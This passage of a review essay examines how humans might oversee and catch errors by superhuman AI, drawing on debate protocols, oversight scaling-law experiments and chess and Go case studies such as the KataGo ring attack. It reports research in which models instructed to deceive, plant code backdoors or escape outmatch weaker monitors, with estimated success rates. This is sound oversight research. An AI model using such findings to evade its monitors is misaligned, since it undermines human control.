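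One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, so that Bob can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that under this rule an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person might need to read only a few sentences of a long legal contract. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version a person could judge may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

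Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make Bob's job easier in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. He only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice must then choose an estimate to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither of them can tell which it is. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true, and Alice will gain very little by disputing any of his estimates.

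This protection also lets Bob defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its claims a little. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly, and she must be able to answer every subquestion herself. If she has no such argument, the protocol rejects her conclusion even if it is true. The protection against dishonest arguments holds only on average across questions. The researchers have corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

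*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a guarantee for each individual question. Bob may reject Alice's argument as too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and that this is false. If she names 66 papers as supporting it, at least 17 of those claims must be false, so Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If she names only 50, one false claim could be enough to create the false majority, so Bob can reject the argument as too fragile. If he picked a claim instead, his chance of finding a false one may be as low as one in 50.

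Each paper's conclusion may also rest on other claims. If the argument has three levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance of success at each, a single debate catches a false conclusion at least one time in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch it 95% of the time. If each claim rests on 99 others at the level below, checking all the basic claims would mean checking about 970,000 of them.

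Li and colleagues also prove a matching limit for any method that can consult human judgment but can't examine how that judgment is made. If an argument fails when any one of its 1,000 steps is wrong, checking it reliably takes on the order of 1,000 human judgments, unless someone already knows which steps to check.

A judge may not need a second expert when the conclusion can survive some mistakes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their alternative, a single system commits to its answers before the judge spot-checks some of them. If the conclusion can be wrong only when more than 5% of the answers are false, then whenever it is wrong, 60 random checks will find at least one false answer more than 95% of the time. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that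 no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

A chess combination is usually fragile in this sense, because one overlooked reply can refute it. Random checks would seldom find that reply, so the judge needs an opponent strong enough to find it. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is easier to check without an opponent.

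### Two impossibility arguments

Yampolskiy argues that people will never fully understand some of the decisions of very advanced AI. He calls AI unexplainable if, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. In one example, a lender's neural network uses 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and the network's weights is accurate but useless, while one that mentions only the two most important facts is clear but inaccurate. He supports his argument with a result about data compression. There are more strings of *N* bits than there are shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information.

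The compression result is correct, but it proves only that some strings can't be shortened, not that any particular decision is like one of them. Yampolskiy also argues that people wouldn't understand even some accurate explanations. He bases this partly on a comparison with explaining things to children, and partly on the suggestion that no one could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. These are reasons to expect a limit to what people can understand, but they don't prove where it lies.

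Even if he is right on both points, people could still recognise many errors. Anyone can multiply 83 by 89 and see that the result isn't 8,051, without knowing where the 89 came from. A forced checkmate proves that the queen sacrifice was sound, however the program found it. Yampolskiy himself describes a proof of correctness as the ideal explanation. His warning about deception is a more direct challenge to debate. He expects advanced systems to be able to tailor believable lies to their listeners, and is surprised that anyone proposes exposing people to competing explanations from AIs.

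In a very different impossibility result, *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) proves that a superhuman general AI cannot exist if a human opponent can read and copy its program, always chooses the best response to its strategy, and has a mind that the AI can't copy or predict. Under the paper's definition, a superhuman AI must outperform the person in at least one game, never be outperformed in any, and never play in a way that experts judge to be below the human average.

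The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. The total payoff grows as the game goes on, but each player wants to be the one who stops it. Under standard game theory, a player who reasons backwards from the last turn should stop immediately, yet in experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue and earn more. An AI that nearly always stopped at once would therefore play below the human average. If an AI continues often enough to avoid that, a person who has read its program can work out when to stop and earn more than the AI does. In both cases, the AI fails to meet Ismail's definition.

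This doesn't rule out superhuman chess programs, which only have to be superhuman at chess. It also doesn't show that people could recognise such a program's errors, because it assumes that the person can find the best response to the program's strategy. In chess, finding that response would require skill that people lack. Anyone can read Stockfish's code, but reading it hasn't enabled people to beat the program.

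### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

None of these theorems gives the odds that a particular overseer will succeed against a particular system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated such odds by having language models of different strengths play four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to detect or stop a "Houdini". The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

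P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and if the Guard is 400 points behind, it is about 9%.

A model's rating in one game can differ from its general ability, which the researchers measured with ratings from a public chatbot leaderboard. They assumed that skill in a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. In three of the games, the Guards improved more with general ability than the Houdinis did. The exception was a game about hiding malicious behaviour, called a backdoor, in a computer program. Stronger Houdinis did better there because their backdoors were more likely to work, though the working ones were no harder to detect.

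Engels and colleagues then modelled oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage must succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead of the trusted model in general ability, but the game favours the Guard by 400 points, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. A single check then succeeds 50% of the time. Two stages of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three stages, the overall success rate falls slightly to 56%. If the game doesn't favour the Guard, adding stages lowers the success rate, from 9% with a single check to 6% with two stages.

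With the best number of stages for each game, the model gives these estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

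A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time in debate, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The estimates for staged oversight come from lines fitted to single-stage games, and they assume that a failure at one stage doesn't affect the next. The players were models of GPT-4o's generation, which current models far surpass, and none of the Guards was a person. The Houdinis also had instructions to deceive or escape, whereas a chess program doesn't disguise its blunders. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people would catch a stronger system's honest mistakes.

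## How expert players judged superhuman chess and Go play

For decades, strong players have studied programs that outplay them, and they have often commented on strange moves. Like case reports in medicine, their remarks can show that something happens, but not how often. Two famous examples involve opposite mistakes. In 2016, Go commentators suspected that a move was an error when it was probably good. In 1997, according to a much-repeated story, the world chess champion took a move caused by a software bug as a sign of deep thought.

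### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol five times in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, against Lee's stones on the fourth. According to *Move 37*, a web page about the game, players had learned over centuries to take territory on the third and fourth lines. A stone on the fifth leaves the opponent too much territory between it and the edge.

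Two days after the game, Blay (2016) wrote in the blog post *Some questions after move 37* that commentators thought the move must be a mistake and that Lee took 15 minutes to return and reply. According to the page *Move 37*, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating live, said "I thought it was a mistake". In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running log of the match, Hassabis (2016) wrote only that several creative moves had surprised the commentators.

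The famous figure of one in 10,000 appears in a first-person text that Google Arts & Culture published with a scene from a film about the match. The writer is apparently Fan Hui, a professional who had earlier lost 5–0 to AlphaGo. He explains that the figure was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. It measures how unfamiliar the move was, not how good it was.

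If the move was sound, the commentators' suspicion was only a mild false alarm, because nobody had asked them for a final verdict. AlphaGo won the game, but a win doesn't prove that any particular move was sound, and nobody has solved Go. In the fourth game of the match, Lee played a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo answered with what the commentators called a mistake, and Lee won. In the fifth game, one commentator thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a similar mistake, but AlphaGo won, and Hassabis suggested that the move might have been creative and effective. The commentators had no independent way to check whether it was a mistake.

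### The bug in Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played six games against IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997 and won the first. On its 44th move of that game, Deep Blue made a rook move that lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that a bug had made the program play a random move. Another builder, Feng-hsiung Hsu, gives a slightly different account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted by BB+ on a chess forum (*Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*). According to Hsu, the program had selected another rook move that would have prolonged the game, but the bug made it play this one instead. The same bug had already made a related program lose a pawn in a training match, and a colleague fixed it that night.

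The evidence about what Kasparov thought is much weaker. The statistician Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell for his book *The Signal and the Noise*, argued that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and that this shook his confidence. Boyd, of the University of Houston, repeats Silver's argument but adds that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play.

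Retellings also confuse this move with another. Finley notes that some accounts place the puzzling move late in the first game and others early in the second. He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admiring a refined move made "while ahead", which can't be the rook move because Deep Blue was losing when it played that. TIME probably confuses the two moves as well when it links the bug to a move that made Kasparov suspect IBM of cheating.

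Even if Silver is right, Kasparov misjudged only why the program had played as it did in the first game. He still punished the error, winning on his next move. The second game is a better example of a missed error. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, in a position that the Chessprogramming wiki describes as possibly drawn. Hsu's book discusses the move under the heading "A Bad Move That Wins". Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overlooked the chance of a draw because he assumed Deep Blue would never allow one, but Campbell admits he doesn't know whether this is true.

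If that account is true, Kasparov did worse against Deep Blue because he assumed it could not make mistakes he would recognise. That assumption may be sensible for amateurs facing modern engines, but Deep Blue won the match by only 3½ points to 2½ and, in Campbell's words, "wasn't that strong".

### A perfect defence that looked bizarre

An older case comes from a solved endgame, so there is no doubt about which moves were sound. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) reprints the account by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played king and queen against king and rook, taking every move from a tablebase he had computed.

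The side with the queen normally wins this endgame. Thompson invited International Masters, players one rank below grandmaster, to take the queen and beat the program. They tried many times and failed. Defenders usually keep the king and rook close together so they can protect each other, but the program sometimes separated them, and the masters didn't know how to respond. They wanted to know why it played this way, but the program gave no explanation, and Thompson could tell them only that the move was in the table.

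The program defended perfectly, so any master who thought one of its defensive moves was a blunder was wrong. Michie doesn't record whether any did. The masters' task was to win, and a master could have recognised that separating the pieces was sound without knowing how to win against it. Michie also doesn't say how many players or games there were, so we can't estimate from his account how often skilled players fail in this way.

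Michie related the case to oversight by imagining two supervisors who must step in if an industrial or military control system malfunctions. The system does something as odd as separating a king and rook in chess, and the supervisors ask each other whether it has broken down. When they ask the system, it only repeats its answer. He concluded that people should be able to refute a system's decisions as well as inspect them.

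### The ring that KataGo thinks is safe

The clearest real errors by a superhuman system come from KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board.

To exploit the weakness, the attacker first builds a small group inside territory that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and starts to fill its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by breaking out or capturing some of the attacker's stones, but it often plays elsewhere until neither is possible. The ring can contain dozens of stones, so losing it usually decides the game.

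In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) examined KataGo's estimates of its own chance of winning during such games. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. A person who relied on this estimate to spot KataGo's errors would have had almost no warning.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to the weakness. He thinks the network counts liberties by passing a running total from each stone to its neighbours. This works if the group is a line or a branching shape, because the total stops when it reaches an end. In a ring the total can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as very safe. Wu was over 70% confident in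 the general idea. Breaking the ring while leaving the rest of the position much the same removed KataGo's error in many of the misjudged positions.

### A program had to find it first

People didn't discover this weakness by watching KataGo play. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against the program and used it to analyse their own games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

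They found it by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned by playing against KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary then won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 possibilities per move, enough to make it stronger than any person. When KataGo examined ten million possibilities per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

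The adversary is a poor Go player in general. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, lists two games in which Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary beat KataGo only because it had learned where KataGo fails.

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. On a public Go server he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, then the strongest available there. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a top professional would beat practically anyone.

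Once people know about the ring, the errors are easy to see. The online guide describes KataGo losing from positions that a weak player could easily win. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that players can readily teach novices to defend against the attack. Recognising the error when it matters therefore seems to take much less skill than beating KataGo in an ordinary game.

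Experts had not found the weakness unaided, but most people who used KataGo had probably never seen it make this mistake. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. People could have recognised the error but had little chance to. Checking KataGo's ordinary moves more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because someone had to create the unusual positions on purpose.

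The adversary also found an earlier weakness, and players disagreed about whether it was an error. It could trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer games. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players didn't accept this as a real flaw. Two human players would have agreed that KataGo had won, because the adversary's stones in KataGo's territory were effectively dead. Whether the pass was an error therefore depended on the scoring rules.

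### Each repair left another opening

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, KataGo had learned to beat the original adversary, which lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the retrained KataGo with a slightly different version of the same trick.

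Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences, neither of which solved the problem. For one, they trained KataGo in nine rounds, each time teaching it to beat the latest adversary and then training a new adversary to beat it. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's.

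| Defended program | Possibilities examined per move | Games won by a new or retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same approach, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same approach, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The last row counts against one part of Wu's explanation. He had suggested that KataGo's type of network made the counting mistake likely because it passes information only between nearby points on the board. The vision transformer doesn't have that restriction and still misjudged rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning by self-play causes the mistake, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to deal with such positions. Other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero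 and FineArt, have the same weakness.

People found some of the newer attacks much harder to copy. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts before one worked against the December 2023 version. The last threat to the ring had to look like a natural move made for some other purpose. A later attack, which used a larger ring, succeeded after only two failures.

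The adversaries also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing, which brings a dead enemy group back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo considered 512 possibilities per move, but was less effective when it searched further. Pelrine could copy the attack only against a version that hardly searched.

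These most recent tests date from 2024, and newer versions of KataGo may resist the attacks better. But when developers improve a system, a human reviewer's knowledge of where it fails can go out of date. Someone who had learned to watch for the original ring would have known the right general kind of danger in the repaired versions, but not the new shapes or the gift of two stones.

### Professionals after AlphaGo

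A much larger dataset shows how professionals' own play changed once superhuman programs became available. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where people seem to learn most from the programs.

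To measure the quality of a move, they asked KataGo for its own choice in the same position and compared the two chances of winning:

Quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in the study's records. A game with its first new sequence at move 10 scores 50, and one with its first at move 20 scores 40.

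The quality of play had changed relatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, and then rose sharply. Novelty rose too, with players leaving known sequences of moves earlier, even though the growing stock of past games makes it harder to play something new early on. Before the programs arrived, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap shrank to about 0.1 points.

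The players seem to have learned something general about which moves work, because memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the quality of the rest had still improved. The quality of moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by then nearly every game had reached a position that the player could not have memorised. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's recommended move.

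The timing makes AlphaGo and its successors a likely cause, but Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to these programs and leave the causal question open. Playing styles had also started to change earlier. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fate of one part of the board depended on what happened elsewhere. This dependence was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, when programs were improving but still far from superhuman, and peaked in 2016–2019. Because the measure describes style rather than quality, the earlier rise doesn't contradict the sudden improvement that Shin and colleagues found.

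Better play is only indirect evidence of better judgement about the programs' errors, because a professional could improve by adopting the programs' recommendations without noticing any of their mistakes. Lee said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Such doubt helps a player learn from a stronger one, but it may also make the player slower to object when the stronger one is wrong.

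The measure of quality has the same limitation. Because KataGo is the judge, a player who correctly rejects one of KataGo's mistakes will usually lose points for it. This probably has little effect on the overall trend, since rings rarely matter in the first 60 moves, but it means the study can't detect whether players recognise a superhuman program's mistakes. Some of the improvement may also reflect players adopting the style of play of programs that resemble KataGo.

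There is still some reason to think that judgement improved, since someone who can find a good reply in a new position has probably also become better at recognising a bad one. But Cerioli and colleagues found that in evenly balanced positions, professionals' errors became more frequent through the late middlegame, as unresolved fights accumulated, while the programs' error rates seemed to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions, where they would find a program's mistakes hardest to check.

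### What the famous cases leave out

Move 37 became famous because it looked wrong and AlphaGo won. Ten years later, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) presented it as the single creative play that demonstrated AI's potential. If AlphaGo had lost the game, people might well remember the same move as a blunder. Looking only at famous moves therefore overstates how often a move that looks wrong turns out to be brilliant. The Deep Blue story has survived partly because a champion fooled by a bug makes a good anecdote, which may also be why people misidentify the move when they retell it.

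The cases also leave out the ordinary moves needed to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. AlphaGo made more than 300 moves in the last three games of its match with Lee, and DeepMind's log records two of them as real or possible mistakes. The log contains remarks made after each game, when everyone knew who had won, and doesn't include a verdict on every move.

The KataGo games have the opposite bias. The adversary steered every game towards positions that KataGo misjudges, so the adversary's win rates don't measure how often KataGo errs in normal play. The researchers also didn't ask players to tell ring positions from sound but strange ones. Pelrine knew which mistake he was trying to provoke, so his task was easier than that of a reviewer who doesn't know whether there is a mistake to find. Studies of grandmasters learning AlphaZero's ideas, or of chess teams choosing among suggested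 moves, come closer to testing the reviewer's task.

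## Chess players choosing among stronger advice

A weak chess player can't find better moves than a strong engine, but might still improve on its play by overruling it only the few times it is wrong. From 2005, when the best programs had just overtaken the best human players, a series of tournaments let players try this for prize money.

### The freestyle tournaments

Eight online "freestyle" tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could use any help, including programs, databases and other people. Players called a person working with a program a "centaur". Some entrants let a program play on its own.

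Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament. They were ordinary club players, with US ratings of 1685 and about 1400. In the final they beat Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster who had his own computers and help from a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½ points to 1½. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of the much more powerful Hydra machines, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), a news report from a chess software company. Kasparov denied suspicions that he was secretly helping them.

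The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually narrowed the choice to three moves or fewer, divided the analysis between them, and compared different programs' evaluations of the best lines. They credited their success to thorough opening preparation, to knowing how each program evaluated particular kinds of position, and to seeing past the programs' "horizon". A program can evaluate a position wrongly if something decisive happens just beyond the number of moves it looks ahead.

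In one game against Dobrov, nearly every program recommended the same pawn move on move 23. The amateurs moved their queen instead, so that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before advancing his centre pawns. They won, but Stephen thought Dobrov's position might already have been lost in practice by move 18. He had tried the opening in hundreds of online games against engines, and preparation like this can win a game without anyone recognising an engine's error during play.

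Other games are clearer examples of a person exploiting an engine's weakness. In March 2007, the eventual winner of the fifth tournament had a position that looked like a certain draw. He knew that engines often misjudged endings with only kings and pawns that were still several moves away, so he looked for a win in such an ending and found one.

*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes a similar case. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing on its own, had come first in the qualifying event (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). In the final, a centaur team lured it into a sharp opening and played a bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves later. Mission Control's search didn't reach the sacrifice until it was too late, and the machine resigned soon after move 26. It finished sixth of ten. The top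 four places went to entrants that Nickel counts as centaurs, though one of them had played as a centaur in only two of its nine games.

The 2006 results were less favourable to people. An entrant running the engine Rybka on its own won the main round of the second tournament with 7½ points out of 8, according to ChessBase. Stephen failed to reach the final, and ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* records that he let a program play his last game by itself. In the final, a team running Hydra came first, Rybka's author Vasik Rajlich came second with his program's help, and Rybka alone came third. Any advantage from human judgement evidently depended on having time to use it. Nickel (2006) explains in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* that the organisers afterwards planned to lengthen the basic thinking time from 45 minutes to an hour so that people could contribute more.

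The advantage was probably small. In Nickel's rating list after the sixth tournament, the entrant who had won the 2006 main round with an unassisted engine was first, 14 points ahead of Rajlich's team, and Mission Control was fourth. Cramton and Stephen's team was 33rd. The ratings of the two unassisted engines are rough because each rests on fewer than 20 games. Teams also had different hardware and opening preparation, which makes it hard to tell how much their overrides mattered. But luck doesn't explain everything, since Rajlich's team won two of the tournaments and Cramton qualified for the 2008 final under another name, as ChessBase reported.

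### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to choose a move, so time pressure is much less of an obstacle. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Jon Edwards, an American, won the federation's 32nd world championship. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives examples of what a person could once add to an engine's advice.

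In one of Edwards's games, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have led to an ending in which he had an extra pawn but his opponent could set up a blockade and draw. Edwards played a rook move instead, reached a different ending and won. He seems to have recognised the engines' error because he understood an ending that lay beyond their search. In a 2017 game, he played a bishop move that seemed at first to lose a piece, but deeper analysis showed it was strong. He calls this idea "human inspired and computer confirmed".

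Edwards thinks such chances have almost disappeared since engines began using neural networks. When he checked his old games with the new engines, he found serious errors in nearly all of them. In the world final he scored two more wins than losses, but one win came from a clerical error and the other apparently from an opponent's withdrawal.

Edwards's hardest game in that final lasted 119 moves. He planned to make his opponent, Sergey Osipov, advance a particular pawn, and needed 37 moves to force it forward one square. He believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules. He tried another approach, and the game was still drawn. Edwards believes the plan was beyond the engines, and he may be right, but the game doesn't show whether it would have won.

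Draws have become steadily more common in the world finals. The figures below for the first 32 finals come from CCLA, a US correspondence chess league.

| World final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

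Even these figures overstate how often one player outplays another. In the 32nd final, one competitor lost 13 games, and only four of the other 123 games had a winner. In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from one player's death, and the ten players who got those wins drew all their other games and shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

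One interpretation is that people now add nothing. If both players follow good engines, neither makes a losing mistake, and a person who overrules the engine can only do harm.

The other is that people still contribute, but the results can't show it. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so replacing a weak engine move with a better one will often only make a drawn position slightly more comfortable. Likewise, a person could make many slightly harmful overrides and still draw. Both players in these games are also centaurs, so if all the finalists were equally good at correcting their engines, their contributions would cancel out.

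Draw rates therefore can't settle the question. A better test would match centaurs against the same engine playing alone, with equal hardware and thinking time, from unbalanced positions in which a small mistake could change the result. Such tests are rare. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, reviewed 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that tested whether people and AI do better together than apart. They point out that it isn't enough to show that people play better with AI. A club player who improves with an engine's help may still play worse than the engine would alone.

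Organisers are looking for ways to separate the players. In Nickel (2025), *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel writes that about 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn, and announces a trial of a new scoring system. A win earns five points, and a draw can be split 3–1 in favour of the player with more material. This may produce clearer winners, but it won't necessarily reward better judgement about engines. The blockaded ending that Edwards rightly avoided would have earned him the larger share of a draw, because he would have been a pawn ahead.

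### A team of two programs and a manager

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated a controlled comparison, which the tournaments lacked. They asked whether choosing well between two advisers requires being better at chess than either. They cite Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, who found that players' results in ordinary chess did not correspond to their results as centaurs.

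Maia, the program trained to imitate human moves, stood in for the person, and no people took part. Its partner was Leela, which learned by playing against itself and has a style that players often describe as alien. Neither program looked ahead through possible continuations. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

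In the main experiment, the researchers used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia, which plays like a good amateur, and weakened Stockfish to suit. They compared several managers:

| Who chose when Maia and Leela disagreed | Average score |
|---|---|
| No manager: Maia played alone | 0.40 |
| No manager: Leela played alone | 0.35 |
| A newer version of Stockfish, searching one step ahead | 0.48 |
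| The same engine, at its best search depth | 0.50 |
| A manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| An approximate oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing their styles was not enough to outscore both. The team did that only when the manager chose well.

The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers played out the rest of the game after each suggestion, with the manager making the later choices. They trained the manager to pick whichever partner had led to the better result. Its input included the position but not the two suggested moves, so it had to predict which partner would do better in that kind of position without evaluating the moves themselves.

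The expert engine could compare both moves and was far stronger at chess. Playing alone at its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent. But it evaluated each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Suppose Leela suggests a sacrifice that wins only if the team then finds five precise moves. The engine would find them, so it approves the sacrifice, but the team loses if Maia and Leela miss one. A modest move from Maia might have given the team a better chance. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the "curse of knowledge" and think it probably explains why greater chess strength helped so little.

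The trained manager had learned from games this team played to the end, so its choices allowed for the mistakes Maia and Leela would probably make later. Choosing well for a team is therefore not quite the same as recognising errors. The sacrifice in the example is sound with perfect play, but the team should still avoid it.

To test whether the manager had become a chess expert itself, the researchers measured which squares its neural network gave most weight to. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. But it gave no special weight to the moves that Maia and Leela would suggest. Such measurements are only indirect evidence of how a network decides, but they suggest that the manager picked up some basic chess without learning to work out the two suggestions and compare them.

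It learned a pattern that was hard to put into words. The researchers compared positions where it chose Maia with positions where it chose Leela, using features such as the number of pieces left and the freedom of each king. No single feature made much difference. A simple formula that added up the features chose the same partner every time. A large neural network using the same features did better, scoring 0.47, so the features contained useful information, but only in complicated combinations. If the error profiles of real systems are this complicated, a person may be able to learn them from experience but not from a short list of warnings.

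The researchers then made one partner much better than the other by using three stronger versions of Leela, each against a correspondingly stronger opponent. In the least unequal team, both managers still improved on Leela playing alone, but the expert engine did better than the trained manager. Knowing the partners therefore mattered more than chess strength only when the team was evenly matched. In the two more unequal teams, neither manager improved on Leela.

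Yet the oracle's results showed that Maia could contribute a good deal even in the most unequal team. The oracle chose between two moves by playing out the game after each one, using the opponent's actual program to generate the opponent's replies. When Maia was the weaker partner, the oracle followed its advice only occasionally, but still did much better than Leela alone. Maia's useful contributions therefore seem to have been few but important. This helps explain why the trained manager did not learn to recognise them, since most of its examples would have shown Leela to be right.

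The result is discouraging for anyone overseeing a superhuman system, because the better the system is, the fewer chances they have to learn when to overrule it, even if some overrides would still be valuable. The oracle's score is also higher than a person could achieve, because nobody can check a decision by seeing how it turns out and then going back.

The experiment doesn't show whether people would do better or worse than the managers. Maia shares some human tendencies, such as favouring captures and checks, but a real player can also ask why an engine recommends a move and explore different replies, while the managers could only choose one of two suggestions. People also get far less practice than the trained manager did, and it was trained for one pair of partners and one opponent.

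### One honest adviser and two liars

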